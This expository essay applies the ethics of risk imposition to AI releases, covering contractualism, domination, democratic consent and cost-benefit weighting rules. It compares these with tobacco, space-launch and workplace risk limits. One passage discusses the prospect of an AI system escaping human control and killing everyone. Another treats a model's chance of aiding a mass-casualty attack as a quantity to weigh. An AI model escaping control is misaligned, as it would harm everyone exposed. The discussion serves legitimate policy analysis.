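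Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Smith imagines a single bullet somewhere among 100,000 revolvers. If each has six chambers, a man who picks one at random and fires it at a sleeper imposes a risk of 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet the sleeper obviously has a complaint. Under a threshold, someone can also avoid infringing rights by spreading a risk over more people. Smith borrows a case from the philosopher David McCarthy in which someone can dump poison in a neighbour's pond or in a river. The pond gives the neighbour a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, while the river gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If those risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that poisoning the river harms somebody, but with a threshold between the two figures, only poisoning the pond infringes anyone's rights. A widely used AI system is more like the river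 because it can impose a small risk on each of many people.

McCarthy prefers to say that people have a right against every risk, but that good enough reasons can outweigh it. For example, a man who suddenly falls ill may take a drug from a stranger's stockpile if he would otherwise die and has no time to ask. But then wanting to make toast must also outweigh a neighbour's right against the small risk of fire, and a right that such a minor reason can outweigh isn't worth much.

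Smith instead measures the risk by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much it would need a special explanation. If making toast killed a neighbour, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. If a game of Russian roulette killed him, they would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. Smith concludes that people have a right against acts whose harmful outcome would not be abnormal enough.

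If Astra makes a serious false statement about 0.3% of candidates in ordinary use, a false conviction needs no special explanation, so the job candidate's risk is closer to roulette than to toast, even though the chance is small. But Smith's measure can give little weight to risks to large populations. If fences and trespassing laws keep people away from the river, dumping the poison there might infringe nobody's rights, even with the same 63% chance that someone gets hurt. A developer might similarly argue that a hospital attack requires a criminal and a string of failures by other people. Smith accepts that anyone who still thinks the river case is worse will need a reason other than individual rights.

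Hansson's solution is to permit risks that are part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This works well for drivers, who endanger one another but all gain from being able to drive, and less well for Jeb, an Amish farmer in Endörfer's paper who lives under a flight path and never flies. Some people will similarly avoid AI altogether and still be exposed to its risks.

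The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving is permissible because each journey carries very little risk and the practice as a whole benefits nearly everyone, including people without cars, who take buses and receive deliveries. The main objection is that this compares the risk of one journey with the benefits of all of them. A surgeon may turn on a light to save a life even if a power surge might then burn someone, but a person who just wants to read cannot use the surgeon's reason to justify the same risk. On the rival account, each act's benefits must justify its own risk, and people who take risks for their own ends must be willing to bear the harm when things go wrong. Quong replies that victims often have no effective way to shift the harm back onto the person who took the risk, so the rival account would forbid too many ordinary activities. Its defenders think that self-defence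 and compensation together protect victims well enough.

Releasing an AI system differs from making a car journey because the developer decides on all the system's uses at once. OpenAI can therefore reasonably count the benefits of every use of Astra. A recruiter using Astra decides only on that use, and cannot excuse a careless shortlist by pointing to medical research done with the same model. OpenAI also cannot use that research to justify a dangerous use that it could block without affecting the research.

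### Before or after the outcome

Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, uses hypothetical agreement to test whether an act is wrong. An act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) explains that people can object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Saving a million recruiters a minute each therefore cannot justify a serious loss to one candidate.

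When the outcome is uncertain, contractualists disagree about how strong that candidate's objection is. Ex ante contractualists consider everyone's prospects beforehand and give less weight to a possible harm the less likely it is. Ex post contractualists give a full-strength objection to whoever will suffer a foreseeable harm, even if nobody yet knows who that is.

Johann Frick supports the ex ante view with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing for each child, in which case the child dies, but otherwise leaves the child unharmed. Frick thinks that avoiding a paralysed leg is worth a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, so beforehand every child has reason to prefer the riskier vaccine. But if it is used, about 1,000 children will die, and each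 of them has a stronger objection than any child would have to a paralysed leg. The ex post view therefore seems to require using the vaccine that paralyses a leg in every child.

A case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau counts against the ex ante view, which discounts each person's objection by their chance of being harmed. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one hidden mine. A villager could remove it but would catch pneumonia, and the explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim. Each labourer's discounted objection is 10 × 1%, or a tenth of the villager's, so the view lets the villager leave the mine in place although someone is certain to be seriously injured. The view also makes it hard to condemn a lottery that forces a few people into dangerous medical experiments, because the expected advances in medicine could improve everyone's prospects before the draw.

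Several philosophers have proposed alternatives. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), recommends an amended ex post view, while Suikkanen would let people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they had to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections by objective risk instead of by what anyone knows. A labourer whose plot contains the mine would then presumably have a nearly full-strength objection, because his risk looks like 1% only to people who don't know where the mine is.

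What developers would owe to people they harm depends partly on whether a risk is judged before the harm occurs (ex ante) or after (ex post). Endörfer supposes that falling aircraft debris will severely injure one in a million people under flight paths, and that $500,000 would fully compensate each victim. Judged ex ante, by expected value, paying everyone 50 cents is as good as paying each victim $500,000. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, who loses an arm, that his 50 cents settled the matter. An ex ante contractualist can reply that people have a general duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers Jeb's whole loss, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, the ex ante view still treats Jeb callously.

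In the screening example, if 600 of 500,000 candidates each lose $4,000 in pay, the same calculation gives an advance payment of $4.80 per candidate. Someone who shares a name with a convicted criminal and has a 6% risk of that loss should get $240, so a flat payment would badly shortchange the people most likely to be hurt. Paying afterwards avoids this, but only if candidates find out what happened to them.

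Endörfer's ex post view remains demanding when the foreseeable harm is death. It can allow ambulances to break traffic rules if this saves more people than it kills. But it generally cannot allow a practice that will foreseeably kill some people for the convenience of others, and Endörfer accepts that this may mean routing flights away from homes.

### Power over other people's risk

A non-user can also object to someone else controlling the risk, even if the risk is small. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being tested there and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

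Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that such families have grounds to complain of domination. Companies had moved their testing from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and no procedure required anyone to consult residents. The companies could expose them to risk at will, with little fear of penalty. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare the residents to an enslaved man whose master lets him do as he likes. The man is still unfree because his master could change his mind. People who depend on a developer's goodwill are vulnerable in a similar way, even if the developer has been careful so far. Some also pay for precautions, or give up activities they value, before any harm occurs.

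One objection is that this condemns too much. Someone playing frisbee in a park also imposes a small risk on others at will, usually without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against an act, but that other considerations, such as the act's benefits, can outweigh it. This is sensible, but it means a developer with a very useful product could still argue that the benefits outweigh the domination. It helps that domination comes in degrees. A frisbee player has little power over strangers, because they can move away, while a company testing cars throughout a city has a great deal.

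Answering the complaint requires limiting the power as well as reducing the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving exposed people a part in the decision, ways to contest it, and institutions that can hold whoever imposes the risk to account. They doubt that money alone would be enough, because a compensated person may still be subject to the company's power. They do not design a procedure for any particular case. For an AI release, useful checks might include a regulator that can stop it, outside evaluators who can publish without the developer's permission, and a complaints process open to people without an account. A consultation would do little to limit the developer's power if the developer were free to ignore it.

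### Risking everyone

Häggström's paper of 6 August 2025 applies the ethics of consent to the possibility that an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone. It compares Sam Altman's decision on whether OpenAI should release GPT-5 to a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and their family. The passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asked, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people who might be at risk.

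OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't refute the argument, since a driver who lands safely on the other side was still reckless. Häggström admits the comparison is imperfect. Nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and GPT-5's benefits could far exceed the five minutes the driver saves. But the stakes are also vastly larger, and Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

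How much the lack of consent matters depends largely on the probability of harm. Häggström would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, but puts current risk levels from AI in double-digit percentages. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will see a release as closer to an everyday act like making toast. Häggström responds that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Even if each release stays under a limit that sounds low, the risks can add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% risk of extinction would be acceptable for AI development as a whole. If each release separately carried that risk, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases.

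Häggström wants democratic consent rather than everyone's individual consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, similarly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The pioneering AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories. Buy-in is weaker than consent because a large majority could give it while others still objected. The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or which countries' publics count.

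Opinion polls give some reason to doubt that developers have public buy-in. Häggström writes that the polls suggest a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race towards superintelligence, and cites a 2023 Vox article on American opinion and a 2025 Time article on British opinion.

Answering a poll is not the same as giving or withholding consent, though. The people surveyed answer for themselves, and nobody authorised them to answer for the rest. They react to a general question about AI rather than to a particular release with known risks and safeguards, and their answers commit no one to anything. Someone who wants to slow the race might still approve of a specific medical system. Even if 60% of respondents favoured a release, that would not give OpenAI permission to endanger the other 40%. Polls can still be used to test claims about what people accept. A developer who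 says that the public has tacitly agreed to the current pace, or would agree if asked, has to explain these results.

There are also serious arguments against giving non-users too much control. As Häggström grants, a veto for every affected person would have stopped the technological progress that created much of the world's wealth. A veto can also harm other non-users who never consented to it, such as a pedestrian hit by a human driver because a safer robotaxi was never released. And it would let one stubborn person block a release, or one greedy person demand payment for allowing it, which is itself a kind of unchecked power.

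This argument is strong against individual vetoes but much weaker against requiring public authorization for the most dangerous releases, because a legislature can permit most systems, attach conditions to some and change its mind later. It is also weaker when the risk is extinction, because the people who hoped to benefit would die with everyone else, and a mistaken ban can be lifted. But delay also harms people, and someone with a fatal illness that AI might help to cure may reasonably accept a gamble that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse.

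## Rules for weighing harm to non-users against the benefits

A developer that cannot get consent from the people its system might kill has to justify the release in some other way, usually by showing that the release does enough good. How much is enough depends on the rule for comparing benefits with harms. Five rules have serious defenders, and applying them to the same release leads to different conclusions.

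Suppose a company launches an AI route planner for drivers. Its 10 million users each save time and fuel worth $50 a year. The planner also sends traffic down previously quiet streets, where the extra cars kill an expected 20 pedestrians a year, none of them users. If the company values each death at $13 million, the benefits come to $500 million a year and the harms to $260 million.

The $13 million is the total price of many small risks that add up to one expected death. Economists often estimate such prices from wages. According to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, American workers who face an annual accident risk of 1 in 100,000 earn about $61 a year more on average, which implies $6.1 million per life ($61 × 100,000). A value of $13 million implies a price of $130 for the same risk.

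### Five rules, one release

In these formulas, bᵢ is what person i gains from the release in a year, pᵢ is the chance that it kills that person, and V is $13 million.

| Rule | The release passes if |
|---|---|
| Equal weight | Σ bᵢ − V Σ pᵢ > 0 |
| Extra weight for unchosen risk | Σ bᵢ − V (Σ pᵢ over users + k Σ pᵢ over non-users) > 0, with k above 1 |
| Individual cap | pᵢ ≤ c for every non-user |
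| Priority to the worse off | Σ wᵢ (bᵢ − V pᵢ) > 0, with a larger wᵢ for people who are worse off |
| Gain for everyone exposed | bᵢ − V pᵢ ≥ 0 for every exposed person |

Equal weighting is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the route planner passes because its benefits exceed its harms by $240 million. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, calls cost-benefit analysis very likely the most used economic method in the United States for judging technological projects. Its main attraction is that it gets the most safety for the money. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason*, warn that when a society's safety policies vary widely in cost-effectiveness, it spends more than it should and gets smaller health gains than it could.

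The problem is that the drivers receive the $500 million while pedestrians are killed. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) appeals to the separateness of persons. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but a gain to a driver does not compensate a pedestrian for any harm.

The simplest response is to multiply harms from unchosen risk by a weight, k. This reflects the pedestrians' lack of consent but still lets a large enough benefit outweigh the harms. With k = 3, the $260 million in harms counts as $780 million, which exceeds the $500 million benefit, so the release fails. The break-even value of k is 500 ÷ 260, or about 1.92. One drawback is that this rule can save fewer people. At k = 3, the company should spend up to $39 million to prevent one pedestrian's death but only $13 million to prevent a driver's, even if the $39 million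 would have saved three drivers.

A cap limits the risk to each person, however much other people gain. Regulators in other fields already use such caps. Suppose the cap is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. If the 20 deaths fall on 100,000 residents of the shortcut streets, each resident faces a risk of 2 in 10,000 and the release fails. If they fall on 100 million pedestrians across the country, each faces a risk of 2 in 10 million and the release passes. But the company could then kill up to 10,000 of those pedestrians a year without breaching the cap. It could also get the original release under the cap by spreading the same traffic over more streets. A cap therefore needs a second rule that limits the total number of deaths.

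Priority to the worse off assumes that a loss matters more to someone who has less. Let wᵢ be the typical driver's income divided by person i's income. If the pedestrians earn half as much as the drivers, their losses count double, the harms rise to $520 million and the release narrowly fails. If they earn twice as much, the harms fall to $130 million. Critics can object that a rich pedestrian's death is no less wrong than a poor one's. The flat $13 million already favours poorer people, because they would typically pay less for their own safety, so an income weight may count the same concern twice. A defender could instead look at how people's whole lives turn out. Someone who dies at thirty would then be among the worst off whatever they earned, and the weight on each death could be very large.

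The requirement that everyone exposed should gain follows Hansson's view that a risk is acceptable only within an arrangement that benefits the person who bears it. If 100,000 residents are exposed, each bears an expected loss of $2,600 a year. Spread over 100 million pedestrians, the loss is $2.60 each, which slightly cheaper deliveries might cover. The company could also pay the 100,000 residents $2,600 each and still leave the drivers $240 million better off, so this rule need not block a release that passes on equal weight. Its weakness is that its result depends on how broadly one defines the arrangement. Nearly everyone gains if the arrangement includes the whole road network, so the rule forbids very little, but if it includes only the route planner, one resident who gets nothing from it can block the launch.

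| Rule | 100,000 people exposed | 100 million people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Passes | Passes |
| Extra weight, k = 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Cap of 1 in 10,000 a year | Fails | Passes |
| Priority, if the exposed earn half as much as users | Fails | Fails |
| Gain for everyone exposed | Fails unless each gains $2,600 a year | Fails unless each gains $2.60 a year |

Rules can be combined. Abbas and colleagues apply their caps first and compare only the systems that pass on net value, so no amount of benefit can justify exceeding a cap. The same order makes sense for a release that endangers non-users, because the cap limits what any one pedestrian has to bear and the sum, with or without a k, limits how many die.

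### When the release also saves lives

Suppose the route planner also takes cars off main roads and prevents an expected 30 pedestrian deaths a year there. Equal weighting adds 30 × $13 million, or $390 million, to the benefits, which raises the surplus to $630 million.

Anyone who uses a k has to decide whether it applies to lives saved as well as lives lost. One reason to apply it to both is that the pedestrians on the main roads did not choose their danger either. If k applies to both, the surplus at k = 3 is $890 million. If it applies only to deaths that the release causes, the surplus is $110 million, and it exists only because drivers save time and fuel. Under this second rule, a city that changed the same routes purely for safety would fail the test even though ten fewer people would die each year, because it would have to save three lives for every one it took. Accepting that result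 requires holding that causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one.

Offsetting is easy to defend if the same people get both effects. If everyone walks on both kinds of street equally often, each pedestrian's total risk falls. Offsetting is harder to defend if the 20 deaths fall on 100,000 residents of the shortcut streets while the 30 lives saved are spread among 10 million people across the region. A resident who also walks on the main roads then faces a risk that is 3 in a million lower there and 200 in a million higher at home. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers risk for some people, or on average, while raising it for others.

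Defenders of offsetting can point out that 30 people will die if the company keeps the old routes, and that these people matter as much as the residents even though nobody can name them. The residents can reply that their street was safe until the company sent cars down it. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others who need organs.

That comparison is not quite fair to the company, because the surgeon needs the patient's body, whereas the route planner would work just as well if it never hurt a resident. Releasing the planner is more like steering a runaway lorry away from a crowd and towards one person, which many people think is permissible. But the company, unlike the lorry driver, has more than two options. Suppose that avoiding the narrowest streets would cost each user $5 a year and prevent 10 of the 20 deaths. That would cost $50 million in total and avoid $130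 million of harm, so the company should do it even if harm to residents counts no more than costs to users. The lives saved on main roads can justify shifting risk onto residents only where the company cannot reasonably avoid it. The company should also publish the deaths prevented and the deaths caused as separate numbers, because "ten fewer deaths" would hide the harm to residents.

### Evidence for a premium on unchosen risk

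The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference between chosen and unchosen risks in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He reasoned that society reaches acceptable balances between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so accident records should reveal them. As Otway and Cohen describe in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Starr estimated the risks and the money value of the benefits for several activities, then plotted voluntary and involuntary ones separately. The two curves were about a factor of 1,000 apart, so people seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times as much risk for the same benefit if they chose it. With a k of 1,000, the route planner would pass only if it killed fewer than one pedestrian every 26 years.

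Otway and Cohen found that Starr's involuntary curve rested on just four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. He counted motor vehicles as involuntary, although drivers choose to drive. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same data by computer, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them. Valuing the benefits differently could also move the points a long way. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

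Starr had not proposed the factor as a standard. In a January 1970 letter, he told the biologist Joshua Lederberg that the paper described past trade-offs approximately and did not advocate any criterion.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Participants rated the existing risks or benefits, stated what level of risk would be acceptable, and scored each activity on nine attributes, including how voluntary its risks were. They generally considered current risks too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. But they accepted higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial.

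Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that people who consider a hazard voluntary also tend to consider it controllable and well known, which makes voluntariness hard to separate from those other qualities. In the studies they review, familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe all seem to influence which risks people accept.

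Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed. Activities that seemed less voluntary also seemed less controllable (a correlation of −0.80 on the scales used), newer, and less well understood by the people exposed to them. But the relationship between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared, so even that part of the earlier result may depend on whom researchers ask and when.

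We can't estimate k for pedestrians from these studies, because participants rated each activity as a whole. Fox-Glassman and Weber told participants to choose a score near the middle if an activity had both voluntary and involuntary risks. Motor vehicles scored about 3 on a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), but that score covers both drivers and the people they hit.

Official premiums for cancer deaths are much smaller than Starr's factor. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016) reports that Britain's safety regulator valued preventing a cancer death at twice the figure for a road death, because of the dread and long illness that precede it, and that the European Commission recommended a factor of 1.5. These premiums are for cancer rather than lack of choice, so they are only a rough guide to what governments find plausible. Even this narrow range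 does not settle whether the release in the example is acceptable, because it passes at 1.5 and fails at 2.

A better argument for some premium comes from how economists derive V. They infer it from the wages workers accept for risks they can, at least in principle, refuse. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their pay is probably lower than what an average pedestrian would want for the same risk. A k above 1 can correct for this even if a death from an unchosen risk is morally no worse than any other.

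### A moral reason or a bias?

*Science, Values, & Risk* describes a common view of technology disputes, in which experts know the real risks and the public is emotional and irrational. If that view were right, a developer could reasonably leave out public reluctance when weighing harms against benefits.

The evidence only partly supports this view. *Rating the Risks* compared experts with three groups of lay people. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that the experts seemed to treat the two as the same thing. Lay ratings depended heavily on dread and on how likely an accident was to be fatal. But Slovic and colleagues point out that lay people estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked to, so they seem to mean something more than yearly deaths by "risk".

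One way to separate reasons from biases is to change one fact at a time and see whether the reluctance remains. Suppose the residents believe that the route planner will kill 2,000 people a year, and stop objecting when they learn that the figure is 20. Their objection came from a mistaken estimate, which the company should correct instead of adding a k. There was a similar gap in estimates for nuclear power. Almost 40% of the respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, while a government reactor study from that era estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

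If the residents object because the system is new, and stop objecting a year later although the deaths continue, newness alone was a poor reason to count those deaths more heavily. Newness can still be a good reason to doubt the company's estimate. Slovic and colleagues make a similar point about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but did great damage to the industry. An accident matters partly as evidence of future trouble, so people who react strongly to a small accident may be sensibly revising their estimate of the risk.

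Some objections should remain even when people are fully informed. A resident may know that the risk is 2 in 10,000, accept an equal risk when skiing, and still object that the drivers get the benefit and that she cannot stop them. This moral reason supports a k for people who gain little and cannot avoid the risk. It gives much less support to a k for dread. Public opinion alone could not justify either k, because deaths in an unpopular minority would not count for less if the public cared little about them.

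### Deciding many cases at once

A driver chooses one route at a time, but a self-driving car company sets a policy for millions of journeys. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that this difference can change which attitude to risk is reasonable. Thoma calls the question of whom an artificial agent acts for the "moral proxy problem". The agent might act for the user or the person it replaces, or for the designers and regulators who control many agents together.

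Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, it will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many conscientious human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that.

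If a designer settles 100 such cases with one rule, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Playing safe now looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that a designer who decides enough independent cases should be risk neutral, considering only the expected number of lives saved and not how widely the results might vary.

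In Thoma's other case, the people at risk are non-users. A self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. A risk-neutral designer therefore makes the car change lanes. This saves 100 lives on average, but it also transfers risk to the people in the other car, who were safe until the self-driving car moved. Thoma deliberately sets aside how to distribute risks fairly, so the argument does not show that the transfer is acceptable. Risk neutrality is compatible with every rule in the table, since a designer can ignore the spread of outcomes and still give some people's deaths extra weight or cap their risk.

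Some philosophers would let users adjust the ethical settings of their own machines, since reasonable people disagree about risk. This is attractive when the user bears the consequences, but much less so when a driver's settings determine how much danger a pedestrian faces, because that choice isn't a private matter for the driver.

Thoma admits that the designer's perspective has drawbacks. Machines will sometimes make choices that a thoughtful person on the spot would reject, and companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make. Responsibility also becomes harder to share, because it seems unfair to blame a car's owner for a choice that only makes sense across 100,000 cars.

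The argument also depends on the cases being independent, and cases handled by copies of one AI system often are not. Suppose all 100 rescues depend on the same untested software, which either works every time or fails every time. The gamble has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Repetition makes the stakes 100 times larger but the result no more predictable, so a designer has as much reason for caution as the coordinator had with a single case.

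### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A shared failure can be far worse than a hundred missed rescues. Suppose the model behind the route planner could also help someone carry out an attack that kills ten million people, and let q be the yearly chance that the release leads to such an attack. At $13 million per death, the attack would cost $130 trillion. The expected yearly harm is $13 million if q is 1 in 10 million, $130 million if q is 1 in a million, and $1.3 billion if q is 1 in 100,000. The original surplus was $240 million, so the release passes only if q is below about 1 in 540,000.

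No one can measure q that precisely. Even after a million years of comparable releases without an attack, a yearly chance of up to 3 in a million would still be statistically plausible. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate and insure against, from uncertainty, which they cannot. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* adds that engineers can calculate how often single parts fail, but that the chance and severity of failure may grow in unknown ways when the parts of a complex system are closely connected. In this example, a guess about q matters more than all the evidence on fuel, time and pedestrians.

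The size of the loss is also open to dispute. Slovic and colleagues discuss proposals to count an accident that kills N people as Nᵃ deaths, where a is greater than 1, because one disaster can damage a society more than the same number of separate deaths would. With a = 1.2, ten million deaths count as about 250 million, and the break-even q falls to about 1 in 14 million. Slovic and colleagues doubt that any simple function of N can capture how much an accident matters to a society.

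Expected value also ignores how outcomes are spread. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but few people would consider them equally good bets. The paper describes several ways of departing from expected value, which lead to different decisions about q.

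Some people ignore very unlikely outcomes, which would spare the developer from guessing but is easy to abuse. If the cut-off is 1 in a million and the chance of an attack is 1 in 50,000, an analyst can divide the attack into 100 separate scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 5 million, and ignore them all. Others dislike unknown probabilities and would assume that q is near the top of the credible range. Others give extra weight to the worst outcomes, even when they know the odds.

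Caution of the last two kinds seems reasonable when the people who would die are not the ones who profit. But the same model might help stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill ten million people, and that probability is a guess too. Both guesses should meet the same standard of evidence. A developer who asks for strong evidence of the danger but accepts weak evidence of the benefit is not really being cautious, and neither is a critic who does the opposite.

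It often helps to compare more options than releasing and refusing. Suppose that restricting the model's most dangerous abilities would reduce users' benefits by 5%, or $25 million a year, and cut q by 90%. The restrictions are worth having if q without them is above about 1 in 4.7 million, and the restricted release passes if q without them is below about 1 in 60,000. Between those figures, releasing with restrictions is the best of the three options. Two analysts whose estimates of q differ by a factor of 70 can therefore agree on what to do, provided they also agree that the restrictions prevent nine attacks in ten.

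## Risk limits set for the public in other fields

Regulators in other fields have had to choose between rules like these, and some have expressed their choice as a number. The four regimes below differ widely in how they treat people who did not choose a risk.

| Regime | What it counts | Who decides | Limit for the public | If the benefits are large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tobacco products (US) | Health gains and losses across the whole population | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No number | They can outweigh harm to non-users |
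| Space launches (US) | Deaths and serious injuries expected from each launch | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 0.0001 expected casualties in total, and a 1-in-a-million chance for any one person | The limits stay the same |
| Workplace hazards (UK) | Yearly risk of death, and accidents that kill many people | Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 a year | They can justify a risk below the limit, but not one above it |
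| Medical research (US) | Risks to the people in the study | Ethics review boards | No number | They can justify more risk to participants, but there is no agreed rule for bystanders |

### Tobacco and the whole population

A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product in the United States usually needs the FDA's permission. The U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products* requires the FDA to refuse if the company has not shown that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA judges this by the risks and benefits to "the population as a whole, including users and nonusers". It must consider whether the product makes tobacco users more or less likely to quit and other people more or less likely to start.

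The nonusers regulators worry about most are potential customers, such as teenagers who might take up vaping. Unlike a pedestrian or a job candidate, they choose the product at some point, though a fourteen-year-old's choice of an addictive drug does little to excuse the seller.

In August 2021, the FDA refused 55,000 flavoured e-cigarette products because the manufacturers had not shown enough benefit to adult smokers to outweigh the risk to young nonusers, Courthouse News reports. A unanimous Supreme Court largely upheld refusals of this kind in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. In August 2026, however, an appeals court held that the repeated refusals amounted to a rule, which the FDA must either rethink or adopt through the proper procedure, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink'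 Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*.

In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, made by Glas. Buyers must prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working away from the phone, and an app runs random biometric checks of the user's identity. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reported that smokers who used the mango and blueberry versions did not do significantly better at switching from cigarettes than those who used a tobacco flavour. The FDA explained in a memo that Glas did not have to show any extra benefit to adults because young people were unlikely to use the product.

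It makes sense to require less benefit when a safeguard has removed most of the risk to nonusers. But the decision then depends almost entirely on the safeguard, so the evidence that it works should be strong. The memo was six pages long and did not give the number of smokers studied, while the one for Juul's menthol products was more than 90 pages long. Ten Democratic senators called the authorisation "shortsighted and reckless".

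Limiting a powerful AI model to approved users is a similar safeguard, but it has to work much better because a criminal who gets past an AI company's checks might harm every patient in a hospital, while a teenager who gets past Glas's lock mainly harms himself.

The tobacco standard also permits harm to one group when others gain more, a trade that many people would dislike. *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"* (2020), a legal analysis, argues that the standard concerns only the net effect on the population's health, so harm to a particular group matters only as part of the total. Suppose a product gives 10,000 smokers five more years of life each and shortens the lives of 20,000 teenagers by one year each. It passes because the net gain is 30,000 years of life. The standard amounts to equal weighting in which only health counts and the company bears the burden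 of proof.

Under the U.S. Code, a tobacco product marketed as less harmful than others must significantly reduce harm to individual users and also benefit the health of the whole population. A product that is safer for every smoker can therefore fail if it attracts too many people who would never have smoked. AI developers could apply both tests to their systems, so that a good result for users would not be enough to justify release.

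### Space launches

A rocket launch endangers people who may not know it is happening. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations limits the expected number of public casualties (deaths or serious injuries) to 0.0001 per launch, and each person's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million. These limits cover debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects, and the FAA decides about other hazards case by case.

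If 100 people each face the maximum individual risk, the collective risk reaches its limit, since 100 × 1 in a million is 1 in 10,000. For a launch that exposes more than 100 people, the collective limit is stricter on average. An operator therefore can't satisfy the rule by spreading the same danger over more people, as the route planner company could under a simple cap. However, the limits apply to each launch separately, so someone who lives beside a spaceport with 100 launches a year could legally face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

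The FAA allows twice the collective risk and ten times the individual risk for "neighboring operations personnel" as for other members of the public. The Federal Register's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019) proposed defining these personnel as members of the public within the launch site or an adjacent one.

These limits do not cover people aboard the rocket. The operator must warn crew and passengers in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must then give written consent. The numerical limits protect everyone below, who cannot refuse the risk as passengers can.

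The limits do not depend on the value of the mission, so launching a hurricane-warning satellite has to meet the same limits as a tourist flight. The FAA can waive its requirements in the public interest, but only if the waiver does not jeopardise public safety.

Rockets can meet these limits without being especially reliable. A rocket with a 5% chance of failure can fly if a failure would cause no more than 0.002 casualties on average (0.0001 ÷ 0.05). Operators achieve this mostly by keeping rockets away from people. They launch over the sea, clear hazard areas and end the flight if a rocket strays.

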